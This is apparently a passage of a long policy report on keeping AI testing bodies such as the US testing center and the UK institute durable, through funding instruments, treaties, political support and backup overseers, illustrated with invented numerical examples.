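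Another problem is that few companies would pay. If five developers split a cost of $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million, and if one left, the other four would each pay $25 million. The draft defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. An equal share would cost a company just above that threshold about 4 percent of its revenue but would be negligible for the biggest developers. Fees based on revenue would be fairer to smaller companies, but they would make the center dependent on one or two very large ones.

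Capture is a greater worry with private auditing, because a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes that developers pay into a common system that would assign them an accredited auditor, so they would fund audits without choosing who does them. But the fee would be voluntary, so a developer unhappy with its auditors could stop paying.

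For a US testing center, the strongest realistic combination is probably an appropriation that never expires and a compulsory fee that the director must collect. Congress would also need to set a minimum for regular funding so that the fee adds to that funding instead of replacing it. Even then, a president could appoint a director who spends the money badly or slowly.

| Instrument | Who can stop the money | When | Example |
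|---|---|---|---|
| Annual US appropriation | The House, the Senate or the president, by refusing to agree | Every year | OTA closed although its statute survived |
| Multi-year US authorization | Nobody needs to, because it provides no money | Does not apply | The draft AI act's $100 million a year |
| Multi-year US appropriation | Congress and the president together, or the president alone if a pocket rescission succeeds | Until the agency commits the money, with the greatest risk near expiry | The IRS lost more than half of its $80 billion |
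| Advance US appropriation | Congress and the president together | Before or after the money becomes available | Public broadcasting lost $1.1 billion |
| UK spending review | The Treasury, or ministers who move money within a department | At the next review, or sooner after a change of government | Department budgets set to 2028–29 |
| EU seven-year budget | The Council and Parliament, within the ceilings | In each annual budget | Ceilings continue if talks on the next framework fail |
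| Industry fees | Congress, or an agency head if collecting them is optional | At renewal, or whenever the agency sets the fee | Congress has renewed drug-review fees since 1992 |
| Trust fund | Congress, by changing the tax or limiting payments | Whenever it passes a new law | Roads got extra money, while nuclear waste money sits unspent |
| Direct draw on the Federal Reserve | Congress, by lowering the cap, or the director, by not asking | At any time | The CFPB's cap fell from 12 to 6.5 percent |
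| Endowment | Whoever controls the body's charter or board | Rarely, unless the government can replace the board | Nesta became an independent charity |

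## Foreign partners and treaties

A foreign government that uses the US center's results has no vote on the center's budget and probably no right to sue if the work stops. It can complain through its diplomats. It can also fund its own testers, which costs more but makes it less dependent on decisions in Washington.

### What a partner risks

Losing control of shared secrets is the hardest loss to repair. If British testers tell their American colleagues how to get past a model's safeguards, Britain can't take that knowledge back if officials with other aims later gain control of it. The testers may trust their contacts at the US center and still wonder who in the White House will read what they send.

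A government that relies on a partner may also neglect its own team, and it can't hire a good one overnight. Suppose a full team costs 10 a year. Relying on a partner costs only 2 a year, for a few people to interpret the results. But if the partner's body stops its work, the government needs three years to build a team and loses 20 in each of them. A small core team would bring the yearly cost to 6 and shorten the gap to one year. The table adds the expected loss to the yearly cost. (These numbers are invented.)

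| Chance that the partner's body stops this year | Rely fully | Keep a core team | Keep a full team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 15 percent | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| 25 percent | 17 | 11 | 10 |

Full reliance on the partner is cheapest if the partner's probability of survival is above 0.90, and a full team is cheapest if that probability is below 0.80. Between those values, the government does best with a small team that mostly repeats its partner's work. This repetition will look wasteful in any year when the partner is still there.

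A foreign government with excellent testers still needs access to models, and the US government may be able to cut off that access. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required approval before any foreign national could use Anthropic's newest models. On its face, the order covered British testers as well as ordinary customers, and the UK institute's larger budget does not protect it from such an order.

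### The US-UK memorandum and the institute network

Britain and the United States agreed on 1 April 2024 to work together on testing. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes "intend to" develop a shared approach to evaluation, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and explore staff exchanges. They also intend to share information across all their activities, as far as national laws and contracts allow.

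The exception for contracts could be large. A company's agreement with one institute may forbid that institute to share findings with the other, so a British official can't tell from the memorandum how much information Britain will receive. But the institutes soon did more than they had promised, and by the end of 2024 they had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

Both governments that made the agreement lost power within ten months. Transformer found the memorandum still formally in place in mid-2026, after the administration had stopped the US center from publishing its assessments. An official in London who checked only whether the agreement still existed would have missed most of what had changed on the US side. Which institution depends more on the other may also have changed, since the UK institute now has more staff and money and seems to find more flaws.

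The international network of AI safety institutes has kept its members but changed its name. Its members in 2026 were the ten that founded it in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025). Earlier that year, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) described the British and American institutes' new names as part of a wider shift in focus from AI's risks to its opportunities.

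The network continued its technical work, and at a meeting in Seoul in 2026 it presented its first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and bring out a model's full capabilities. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AISI, describes the guidance as building on an earlier document from NIST, so American methods still shaped the network's work.

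Shared testing methods are likely to stay useful to a partner, because a Canadian tester who has learned them can use them with any other institute, or alone if the network collapses. Private findings are more valuable, but a partner can't count on receiving them as much. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should explain their aims and methods openly while withholding details that would help an attacker. A foreign government that sees only the public version can judge whether the test was sound, but it may not learn enough to fix a flaw the test found if its own systems share it.

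The network's survival is only weak evidence of commitment, because membership requires little. A government that has lost interest can remain a member and send someone to the meetings.

### How a treaty adds credibility

A treaty usually needs approval from more people than a memorandum does. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve it. But *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) notes that, under the conventional but still controversial view, a president can withdraw the country from a treaty without Congress. On that view, a treaty is harder to join than to leave, which is the reverse of entrenchment.

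Some other countries limit their leaders' power to leave treaties more than the United States does. British courts ruled that ministers needed parliamentary approval before taking the country out of the European Union, and a South African court ruled the same for the International Criminal Court. American courts have so far declined to review presidential withdrawals from treaties.

A notice period gives partners time to prepare. In the example above with a 15 percent chance of reversal, a year's notice would lower the expected cost of full reliance from 11 to 8, because the government could start hiring while results were still arriving. Three months' notice would lower it only to 10.25. Both reductions depend on the departing partner cooperating until the notice period ends. It has some legal reason to do so, because a state remains responsible for violations it committed before its exit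 took effect (Helfer 2010, *Exiting Custom*).

A notice period can also outlast the government that gave notice. Donald Trump told the World Health Organization in July 2020 that the United States would leave in a year, and Joe Biden canceled the withdrawal on his first day in office the following January. Trump restarted the withdrawal on the first day of his second term, and it took effect in January 2026. A year's notice therefore offers some protection against a government near the end of its term, but much less against one that has just taken office.

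Members are also more likely to stay if they would lose something by leaving. Helfer points out that the remaining members can try to exclude a former member from a treaty's benefits, but their ability to do so depends on what the treaty regulates. Testing institutes can stop sending a former partner their private reports, but they can't take back methods they have already published. Publishing methods makes the network useful to everyone, but it also means a member loses less by leaving. The United States might lose less than most members, because its officials could still deal directly with American developers.

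Leaving a treaty is a public act, and Helfer asks why any government would do it when it could break its promises in private and probably escape notice. For testing partnerships, quiet neglect seems a greater danger than withdrawal. An institute can formally remain a partner while sending fewer results or sending them too late to matter. A treaty could make this harder to hide by requiring members to report how many tests they ran, how many results they shared and how long sharing took.

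The effect on a government's reputation is less clear. Helfer expects a state that follows the exit procedure and explains itself to suffer relatively little harm, though abandoning a whole organization may hurt it more than breaking one promise. Helfer also compares an exit clause to insurance. Governments may promise more if they can leave an agreement that turns out badly, but some will use the clause opportunistically.

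### Suspending a promise without leaving

An escape clause lets a government depart from its promise without leaving the agreement, under stated conditions or for a stated penalty. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in 2001 that such clauses can make trade agreements more durable, because a government signing an agreement can't know when it will face pressure at home that it can't resist.

Suppose a government values its future cooperation with a testing partner at 6. In an ordinary year, it could gain 1 by withholding results it had promised to share, but it would lose 6 if that ended the agreement, so it shares them. In one year out of five, a crisis raises the gain to 10. The government then withholds the results and accepts the end of the agreement, which therefore lasts five years on average.

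Now suppose the agreement allows a one-year suspension with a penalty of 3. Suspending in an ordinary year would gain the government only 1, so it still shares results. In a crisis, suspending gains it 10, minus the penalty of 3, and preserves future cooperation worth 6, for a total of 13. Leaving would give it only 10, so it stays. If the penalty were less than 1, the government would suspend every year, and if it were more than 6, the government would leave in a crisis rather than suspend.

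The partner also gains. In the survival model, an agreement with a yearly survival probability of 0.8 is worth about 4.2 years' benefit, well below the eight years' benefit that the participant gave up in the main example. An agreement that never ends but delivers nothing in one out of five later years is worth about 16 years' benefit.

Deciding what a government should give its partners in return for a suspension would be difficult. A government that suspends a trade promise can compensate its partners by lowering tariffs on other goods, but AI testing has no obvious equivalent. The testers could demand written reasons and stop sending their own results for the year. That might be enough for a short suspension, but during a long one the testers would find other jobs and there would be little left to resume. The clause also does nothing about a government that quietly sends less, since that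 government is already getting the benefit of a suspension without compensating anyone.

### How often states leave

States rarely withdraw formally from treaties. United Nations records for 1945 to 2010 contain 74,255 ratifications of multilateral treaties and 572 unilateral withdrawals, or about one withdrawal for every 130 ratifications. This offers a partner only limited reassurance, because the count leaves out states that stayed in a treaty but ignored it, and many treaties require little that members weren't already doing.

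This last problem makes it hard to tell whether treaties change behavior at all. The political scientists Beth Simmons and Jana von Stein have disputed whether treaties constrain states or only attract those already willing to comply. Suppose that, with or without a treaty, 60 countries would share their test results 95 percent of the time and 40 others would do so half the time. If only the first group joins, comparing members with outsiders will make the treaty seem to raise sharing by 45 percentage points, even though it has no effect.

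If only willing states join a treaty, membership can help a government identify reliable partners. But joining reveals only the intentions of the government that joined, and a successor may have different ones. A treaty that only selects willing states therefore does little about turnover risk, which is what foreign partners of the US center have most reason to fear.

Some states have left organizations whose rules did not provide for withdrawal. Helfer cites Indonesia, which left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies, which left the World Health Organization in the 1950s. They all returned within a few years and accepted the organizations' description of their absence as a temporary pause in participation. States often paid part of the dues they had missed.

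Organizations also tend to survive when a single member leaves. Using data on withdrawals from 1815 to 2014, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that individual departures generally had no effect on an organization's risk of dying, but the risk rose as a larger share of the members left. When the dominant power in a region left, the organization tended to survive, and many of these powers later came back, often after reforms. A dominant power may be more willing to leave an organization that it expects to last, so this pattern doesn't show that the departures helped.

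The same study counts only organizations with a formal agreement and an independent secretariat, so its results don't carry over well to a loose network of institutes. AI testing also moves faster than most diplomacy. A member that rejoins a health agency after five years can resume much of the same work, but a returning AI testing partner would find different models and probably different people.

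Recent American withdrawals are a further reason for caution, and foreign governments would be unwise to estimate the chance of an American exit from the average exit rate of all countries since 1945. Kraus lists several agreements that Trump left or tried to leave in his first term, including the Open Skies Treaty, the nuclear deal with Iran and the Paris climate agreement. Biden rejoined the Paris agreement in 2021, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal when he returned to office. In January 2026 he ordered the United States out of 66 more international bodies, including the UN's 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved.

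### The Council of Europe convention

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened for signature what it calls the first legally binding international treaty on keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, after Albania signed in June.

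Signing the Council of Europe's AI convention doesn't bind a state to its terms. By October 2026 only the European Union had ratified it, according to the status table in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. To come into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU isn't a member, so four more parties must ratify, including at least three members. Even if all four ratified on 5 December 2026, the convention would not come into force until 1 April 2027.

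The Council of Europe's convention (2024) requires each party to establish or designate a body to oversee compliance, and to ensure that it is independent and has the powers, expertise and resources it needs. On its face, this means that a government that underfunded its oversight body would be breaking international law as well as disappointing its partners.

But this rule protects only bodies that oversee compliance with the convention. A government could give that job to its data protection regulator, then close its AI testing institute without breaking the rule. Members also don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, which now include much of the American and British testing.

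Enforcement is also mild. Members must report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it has no inspectors. A member can withdraw at any time, effective on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period. A partner that needed three years to build a testing team would still lack one for most of that time after the withdrawal took effect.

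The United States seems unlikely to ratify the convention soon. Even the Biden administration, which signed it, had sought exemptions for private companies, and its successor objects to much international regulation of AI. At present, the convention offers almost nothing to a Canadian or Japanese government that wants dependable access to American test results.

### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

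The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 deals more directly with testing. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, France, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. But *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary joined the discussions.

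The agreement's signatories promised to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. If Britain later stopped publishing, as the United States did in June, its foreign partners could point to a specific promise it had broken. They would still have no penalty to impose, and a government can avoid the charge of breaking its promise by calling more of its findings sensitive.

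The Paris Call's other promises are looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Signatories will explore whether a new mechanism for sharing incident reports would help, and they recognize the institute network's potential role but give the network no money or staff. Stanciuc reported criticism from the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration is too weak, and noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. The declaration also has no exit clause, since a signatory can simply stop complying.

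Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes for something larger. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" that Britain would seek to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would rest on four principles:

- People can direct AI systems, notice when they go wrong and step in.
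- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The UK institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) puts the Manchester summit in November 2027 but suggests Burnham's timetable could change dramatically. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), relaying a Politico report, describes American reservations, internal disagreements and very tight deadlines. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations aren't legally binding, so a compact that both Washington and Beijing accepted might contain little more than the Paris Call.

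Britain also plans to seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order is awkward because Burnham has offered the UK institute's expertise to other countries, which invites them to depend on a body that has no basis in statute and that a British minister could redirect alone. An act of Parliament wouldn't make the institute permanent, but Britain could pass one without other countries' consent, and it would give potential partners better evidence of Britain's intentions than another declaration.

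### Treaties that found an organization

None of these instruments would create a body that could test a model if national governments lost interest. Nuclear policy has both a treaty that restricts what states do and a treaty that set up an agency. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work under a separate treaty in 1957, carries out those inspections. It has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of more than €400 million a year.

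Having its own staff gives the IAEA some protection that a national institute lacks. A new American president can dismiss the head of the US center but not the IAEA's director general, and the agency's experts don't lose their jobs because of an election in one country. Its funding is less secure, because the United States pays about a quarter of the regular budget and could do serious damage by withholding its share. Helfer describes how the United States withdrew, along with its funding, from UNESCO and the International Labour Organization to press them to change, then rejoined both.

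Another limit is that a country can end inspectors' access. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month. The agency kept its staff, budget and work elsewhere, and could still study North Korea from satellite images, but it had lost access to the country's nuclear sites.

An international AI testing agency could lose access in the same way. If the United States left, the agency might keep its testers, computers and remaining members, but American developers might stop showing it their unreleased models. That would hurt the agency more than North Korea's exit hurt the IAEA, which still had many other countries to inspect.

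CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, depends less on its members' permission because it produces its own data. The laboratory kept running after Spain left in 1969, and Spain returned in 1983. An AI agency could come closest to this independence by testing open-weight models, which anyone can download and no government can fully recall. It could also develop test methods and train people from countries that can't support a full institute.

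| Instrument | What members promise | Staff and money of its own | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-UK memorandum | To try to share methods, tests and information | None | By stopping |
| Institute network | To work on common methods | None, with Britain as coordinator | By stopping |
| Paris Call | To publish non-sensitive findings and share warnings | None | By stopping |
| Council of Europe convention | To protect human rights and maintain national oversight | Help from the Council's existing secretariat | About three to four months after notice |
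| Non-Proliferation Treaty | For most members, to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections | None, since the IAEA inspects | Three months' notice, with reasons |
| IAEA | To fund and support a shared agency | About 2,500 staff and over €400 million a year | Written notice |

A new agency would therefore need both kinds of agreement, one to give it staff and money and another to require its members to allow testing of their developers' models. The second would be harder to negotiate, because the countries with the most advanced developers would give up the most. Even the first takes time. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and it came into being in July 1957. If governments agreed in Manchester in November 2027 to found an AI agency and moved at the same speed, it would open in mid-2031.

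## Political support, reputation and backup institutions

In the first half of 2025 the Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development, which was established in statute, but kept the AI Safety Institute, which wasn't. Legal protection can't explain these outcomes. On a rival account, public bodies last when powerful groups would miss them, and laws matter much less. The aid agency spent tens of billions of dollars a year, mostly on people abroad who can't vote in American elections. The institute cost very little, and most of the country's largest technology companies wanted it.

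### How a policy creates its own defenders

Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the way a policy changes the politics that later decide its fate. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik followed American reforms in taxation, farm subsidies, airlines and other fields after they became law. He argues that lasting reforms break up the old set of interests around a policy and replace it with a new one.

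Airline deregulation, one of his cases, illustrates the steps. Until 1978 a federal board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Congress phased out those controls and then closed the board, which left no office to run them if anyone wanted them back. Airlines rebuilt their networks around hub airports, and new carriers entered the market. To reverse the reform, a later Congress would have had to wreck those investments and fight the companies that had made them.

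These are also the investments that the risk of reversal discourages, so a policy may have to look durable before it gains such defenders.

AI testing isn't an obvious candidate for this process. Patashnik said on political scientist Matt Grossmann's policy research podcast that it is hard to build a broad coalition around public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of a disease, even if they do a lot of good in total. He also thinks that organized interest groups matter more in the long run than opinion polls taken when a law passes, and that larger programs tend to outlast tiny ones. A center with a budget of $10 million a year and benefits that most people never notice is therefore badly placed to last, unless organized groups want it.

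Feedback can also work against a policy. SoRelle (2025), reviewing Patashnik's later book *Countermobilization*, describes reforms that provoked sustained counterattacks, such as the decade-long fight to overturn the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. A testing body that delayed a major product might gain its first organized opponents in the same way.

### A reputation for competence

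Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) gives another reason why politicians leave some agencies alone. Carpenter studied American agencies from 1862 to 1928 and argued that a few, including the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture, gained real freedom from the politicians above them. Their officials persuaded many different groups that the agency could do something better than anyone else could. Overruling it then became politically damaging, so politicians often accepted policies they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

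An agency with this kind of reputation needs to look hard to replace, and its admirers need to be varied enough that no single group controls it. The US center has had trouble looking hard to replace. Budd called its parent agency's experts a trusted resource for the leading developers, but the president could turn to the NSA, an older and much larger organization, for cyber testing. The pause in public reports makes the problem worse because it keeps outsiders from seeing the center's work.

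### How long federal programs last

The best-known study of program survival is by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010). It covers all 2,059 federal programs established between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Cuts, alterations and terminations were more common when control of Congress switched parties, and terminations spiked in Ronald Reagan's first year as president.

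In his interview with Grossmann, Patashnik cited estimates that a program has a 4 to 5 percent chance of ending or changing substantially in each of its first ten years, and about a 1 percent chance of ending outright. He also cited an estimate that about 15 percent of programs end within 20 years. These figures imply that 34 to 40 percent of programs end or change substantially within ten years, though fewer than 10 percent end, and that the yearly chance of ending falls to roughly 0.6 percent in the second decade.

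Patashnik thinks programs become safer over time because they need time to build a constituency. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear even if no program became safer, as long as the fragile ones closed first, as in the earlier example of agency lifespans. The effect of party control is more informative, because the programs' survival varied with which party held power even though Congress had enacted them.

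An average young program has a yearly survival probability of 0.95 to 0.96, which is durable enough for the expert or company in the main survival example, where the break-even figure is about 0.92. But the US center isn't average, because Congress never enacted it. Researchers counting changes to programs also might not have counted an order to stop publishing.

Patashnik advises giving short expiry dates to programs that will quickly win strong supporters, and at least a decade to those with scattered beneficiaries. AI testing seems to belong in the second group, but the two leading pending bills would let the center's legal basis lapse, one after five years and the other after three. On the other hand, Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, whom Patashnik also cites, find that laws passed with votes from both parties are less likely to be repealed. The House committee's unanimous vote for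 the center is therefore a good sign for its durability, if the bill becomes law.

### Why the US center survived 2025

The institute's prospects looked poor when Trump returned to office. In his first week he revoked the Biden order on AI and told officials to review everything done under it (Brookings, *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* had already noted that Ted Cruz, the incoming chairman of the Senate committee that handles technology, was a vocal critic of that order. In February, Fortune (2025) called the institute "effectively done for" after reports that as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees would lose their jobs.

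The institute also had unusually broad support. In October 2024, the technology trade association ITI and the advocacy group ARI sent congressional leaders a letter asking Congress to put the institute into law by the end of the year (ITI and ARI, 2024). Its more than 60 signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Bipartisan bills to put the institute into law had advanced in both chambers, but Congress passed neither.

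The supporters tried again in March 2025, after NIST had fired 73 probationary employees. According to Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025), trade and advocacy groups warned Lutnick against further cuts and reminded him that NIST's work on AI began in Trump's first term. They proposed "a reshaped approach" that would serve security and economic aims.

Three months later Lutnick adopted something close to that. The Commerce Department said the renamed center would be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing. The center's new instructions, quoted by Tech Policy Press, also included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

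In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, as attributing the center's continuation to support from lawmakers, industry groups and the public. Carson's organization had campaigned for the institute, so he had an interest in that explanation. It fits the sequence of events, but there are other possible explanations. Closing the center would have saved almost no money, and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 gave the administration its own reason to want people who could test foreign models. Support probably helped, but it is hard to say how much.

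### What support protects

The supporters' offer in March 2025 traded some of the institute's purpose for its survival. Patashnik describes a similar pattern in the Affordable Care Act. The law and its popular ban on charging people more for existing illnesses survived ten years of attacks. But Congress repealed the tax on expensive health plans and the board meant to restrain costs, which had few political supporters even though economists had considered them among the law's most important parts.

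A testing center might have a similar mix of supporters. Suppose companies value its private tests, security agencies value its classified work, and independent researchers value its public reports. Closing the center would cost a president 5 in lost support from the companies, 3 from the agencies and 1 from the researchers. If he gains 2 by stopping the reports, he'll stop them, since only the researchers will object. He would need to gain more than 9 to close the center. (These numbers are invented.)

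Something like this happened in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that by May, Anthropic's Mythos model had made the administration more interested in oversight, so demand for the center's kind of work had grown. But the White House's subsequent executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave other agencies the lead and had them consult the Commerce Department through NIST. Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer, told Axios that the center's absence was "hard to ignore".

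Industry did influence that order. The administration had scrapped a stricter version two weeks earlier after companies complained, and it cut the requested period of early access from 90 days to about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). OpenAI also called for a stronger center about a week before news broke that officials had paused the center's reports. The companies got the change that affected their release dates, but nobody outside knows how hard they lobbied over the center's reports.

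Support can protect a body's purpose when the supporters depend on its work. NIST also publishes a framework for managing the risks of AI, which many businesses use to decide how to deploy it. In February 2026, technology, banking, car and cable trade groups asked Lutnick to leave the framework alone. Lobbyists told Axios they feared officials would cut parts of it for being "woke", after businesses had spent time and money on the guidelines (*Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework*, 2026). The trade groups were defending the framework's contents as well as its existence, as policy feedback would predict.

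Few organizations have built anything comparable around the center's model reviews. NIST's facial recognition tests could be an example to follow. Since 2017 the agency has ranked the accuracy of software that developers submit voluntarily, and Brookings points out that customers need this information to compare products. If hospitals and insurers came to rely on published AI tests in the same way, they would notice if the tests stopped.

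That can't happen while the results are secret. The administration has also withheld key documents about its voluntary testing framework from the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement reached after a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Security agencies as customers or competitors

The UK institute has tied itself more closely to national security agencies, which tend to keep their influence when governments change. Its interim director came from GCHQ, and its team on criminal misuse works with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Whittlestone argues in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that such work can appeal to politicians who don't care about AI safety, because it also helps a country understand and defend against foreign threats.

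The British institute and the American center both do security work. Britain's security agencies are largely the institute's customers, so they would lose something if it closed. The NSA is the center's partner but could also replace it. Because the NSA has its own testers, it has less reason to defend the center and may benefit from taking over its duties.

Support from security officials has also shaped the British institute's purpose. When the institute changed its name, it left work on bias and freedom of speech to others. Intelligence officials also have little use for public reports, so their support is unlikely to protect the institute's ability to publish them.

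### The price of industry support

A testing body that relies on companies to defend it may avoid publishing findings they dislike, even if its director cares only about the public. Suppose the body does work worth 1 a year and has a yearly survival probability of 0.95. With the same discounting as before, its future work is worth about 9.3. Publishing a harsh finding would produce a benefit of 3 but anger companies and lower the yearly survival probability to 0.85, reducing the value of future work to about 4.2. The director withholds the finding because the loss of 5.1 would exceed the benefit of 3.

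This reasoning is weak because the director will face the same choice next year. If the body suppresses every important finding, its work is worth less than 1 a year, so there is less reason to protect it.

The center's early record is better than this example might suggest. In November 2024, three months after signing an agreement with Anthropic, it reported that its researchers had used publicly known methods to get past the safeguards of the company's new model. The reports that Budd praised in 2026 were about DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor whose flaws American developers are happy to see published. The focus on DeepSeek might reflect the administration's interest in China more than deference to industry, but a few reports aren't enough to tell.

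Carpenter's point about varied supporters suggests a partial remedy, since a body that companies, security agencies, hospitals and foreign partners all value can risk annoying one of them. The July 2024 letter that the Federation of American Scientists (2024) helped organize included a promise that companies would continue to have a voice in standards, so at least some of the center's supporters expected influence in return.

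### Several overseers

Governments could also worry less about preserving any one body and make sure that others can do its work. Some backups already exist. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois legislators passed a similar bill this year that adds outside audits, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The EU can demand access to models, and the UK institute tests them by agreement. Private auditors could provide another backup.

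If each of four overseers has a 30 percent chance of failing over the next five years, and the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8 percent.

Suppose that 10 of those 30 percentage points come from a shared cause, such as the leading developers refusing access to everyone. If that doesn't happen, each overseer has about a 22 percent chance of failing for reasons of its own. Each overseer's total risk is still 30 percent, but the chance of losing all of them is much higher than if they failed independently.

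| Number of overseers | All fail, with independent causes | All fail, with a 10 percent shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 percent | 30 percent |
| 2 | 9 percent | 14.4 percent |
| 3 | 2.7 percent | 11 percent |
| 4 | 0.8 percent | 10.2 percent |

With a shared cause, the risk can't fall below 10 percent, however many overseers there are. After the second or third overseer, reducing the shared risk helps more than adding another.

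The existing overseers share several such risks. Most of the leading developers are American, so one order from Washington could cut off testers in both London and Brussels. The export controls of June 2026 came close to doing that. The draft Great American AI Act would bar states from regulating model development for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect the California, New York and Illinois measures most, so one act of Congress could disable all three. The states do have defenders in the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a broader ten-year ban.

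Private auditors would depend on developers for their fees and, under the same draft, on the US center for their licenses. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, the director of national intelligence may allow the industry to create a self-regulatory organization. This organization would depend on the companies it oversaw. It might help with common standards, but it would be a poor backup if those companies stopped cooperating.

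The overseers also do different jobs, so losing one can leave a gap in oversight even if the other three survive. A state that receives a developer's incident report may have nobody who can check it against the model, and a British tester can't replace an American one who works with classified intelligence.

Redundancy can also hurt an overseer politically, because one with good substitutes is easier to close. Carpenter's agencies were safe partly because nobody else could do their work, and congressional critics of the Office of Technology Assessment accused it of duplication. A sensible compromise might be for overseers to share methods and keep enough staff to take over one another's most important tests, while each specializes in something its own government would not want to lose.

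## When binding future governments is a mistake

Statutes, protected budgets, treaties and loyal supporters can all stop a later government from undoing an oversight body. But sometimes that government will be right to undo it. Voters may have elected the government to do so, or the body may be testing for the wrong dangers or doing poor work.

### The voters' right to change their minds

A majority that passes a law has no obvious right to stop another majority from repealing it ten years later. The later majority knows more about how the law has worked and has to live with it. If the earlier majority can bind the later one, winning an old election gives people more power than winning a recent one, and some current voters were too young to vote in the old one.

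Courts and most legal scholars accept a version of this argument, and hold that one legislature may not bind its successors. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argue for discarding that rule. They imagine a law that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds vote to repeal either the ban or the voting requirement. They compare it with a law that replaces the park's smooth paths with gravel. A later majority that wants cyclists back can be frustrated by either law, because it may lack the votes to repeal the first or the money to repave the paths after the second. They argue that if the gravel is acceptable, the voting rule should be too. They also point out that entrenchment has benefits. For example, lenders may charge a government less interest if its successors need a supermajority to repudiate the debt.

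The gravel example is a good answer to the claim that all binding is undemocratic, since every lasting policy limits later choices. It is less convincing as a defense of strict voting rules. A majority that wants smooth paths badly enough can pay for them, but it can't repeal the ban unless it reaches two-thirds, however much it cares.

Doran (2018), in *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy*, quotes a 2003 reply by John Roberts, a law professor, and Erwin Chemerinsky. They feared that entrenchment would magnify the effects of "temporary radical majorities" and wanted each legislature to reassess the need for new policies. Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, objects that Posner and Vermeule never settle whether courts should enforce an entrenched law. That is the practical question for a company or a foreign partner, because a law that no court will enforce protects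 them only as long as later legislatures choose to respect it.

As a compromise, Rappaport and McGinnis (2003) propose in *Symmetric Entrenchment* to presume that an entrenched law is desirable only if it passed by the same supermajority needed to repeal it. Suppose 51 percent of a legislature passes a law that takes a two-thirds vote to repeal. Its supporters could lose a third of their seats and still block repeal with the remaining 34 percent. If the law had needed two-thirds to pass, its supporters would first have had to persuade many of their opponents. The unanimous House committee vote for the US center suggests that a modest testing law might meet this standard, though a stronger one probably wouldn't.

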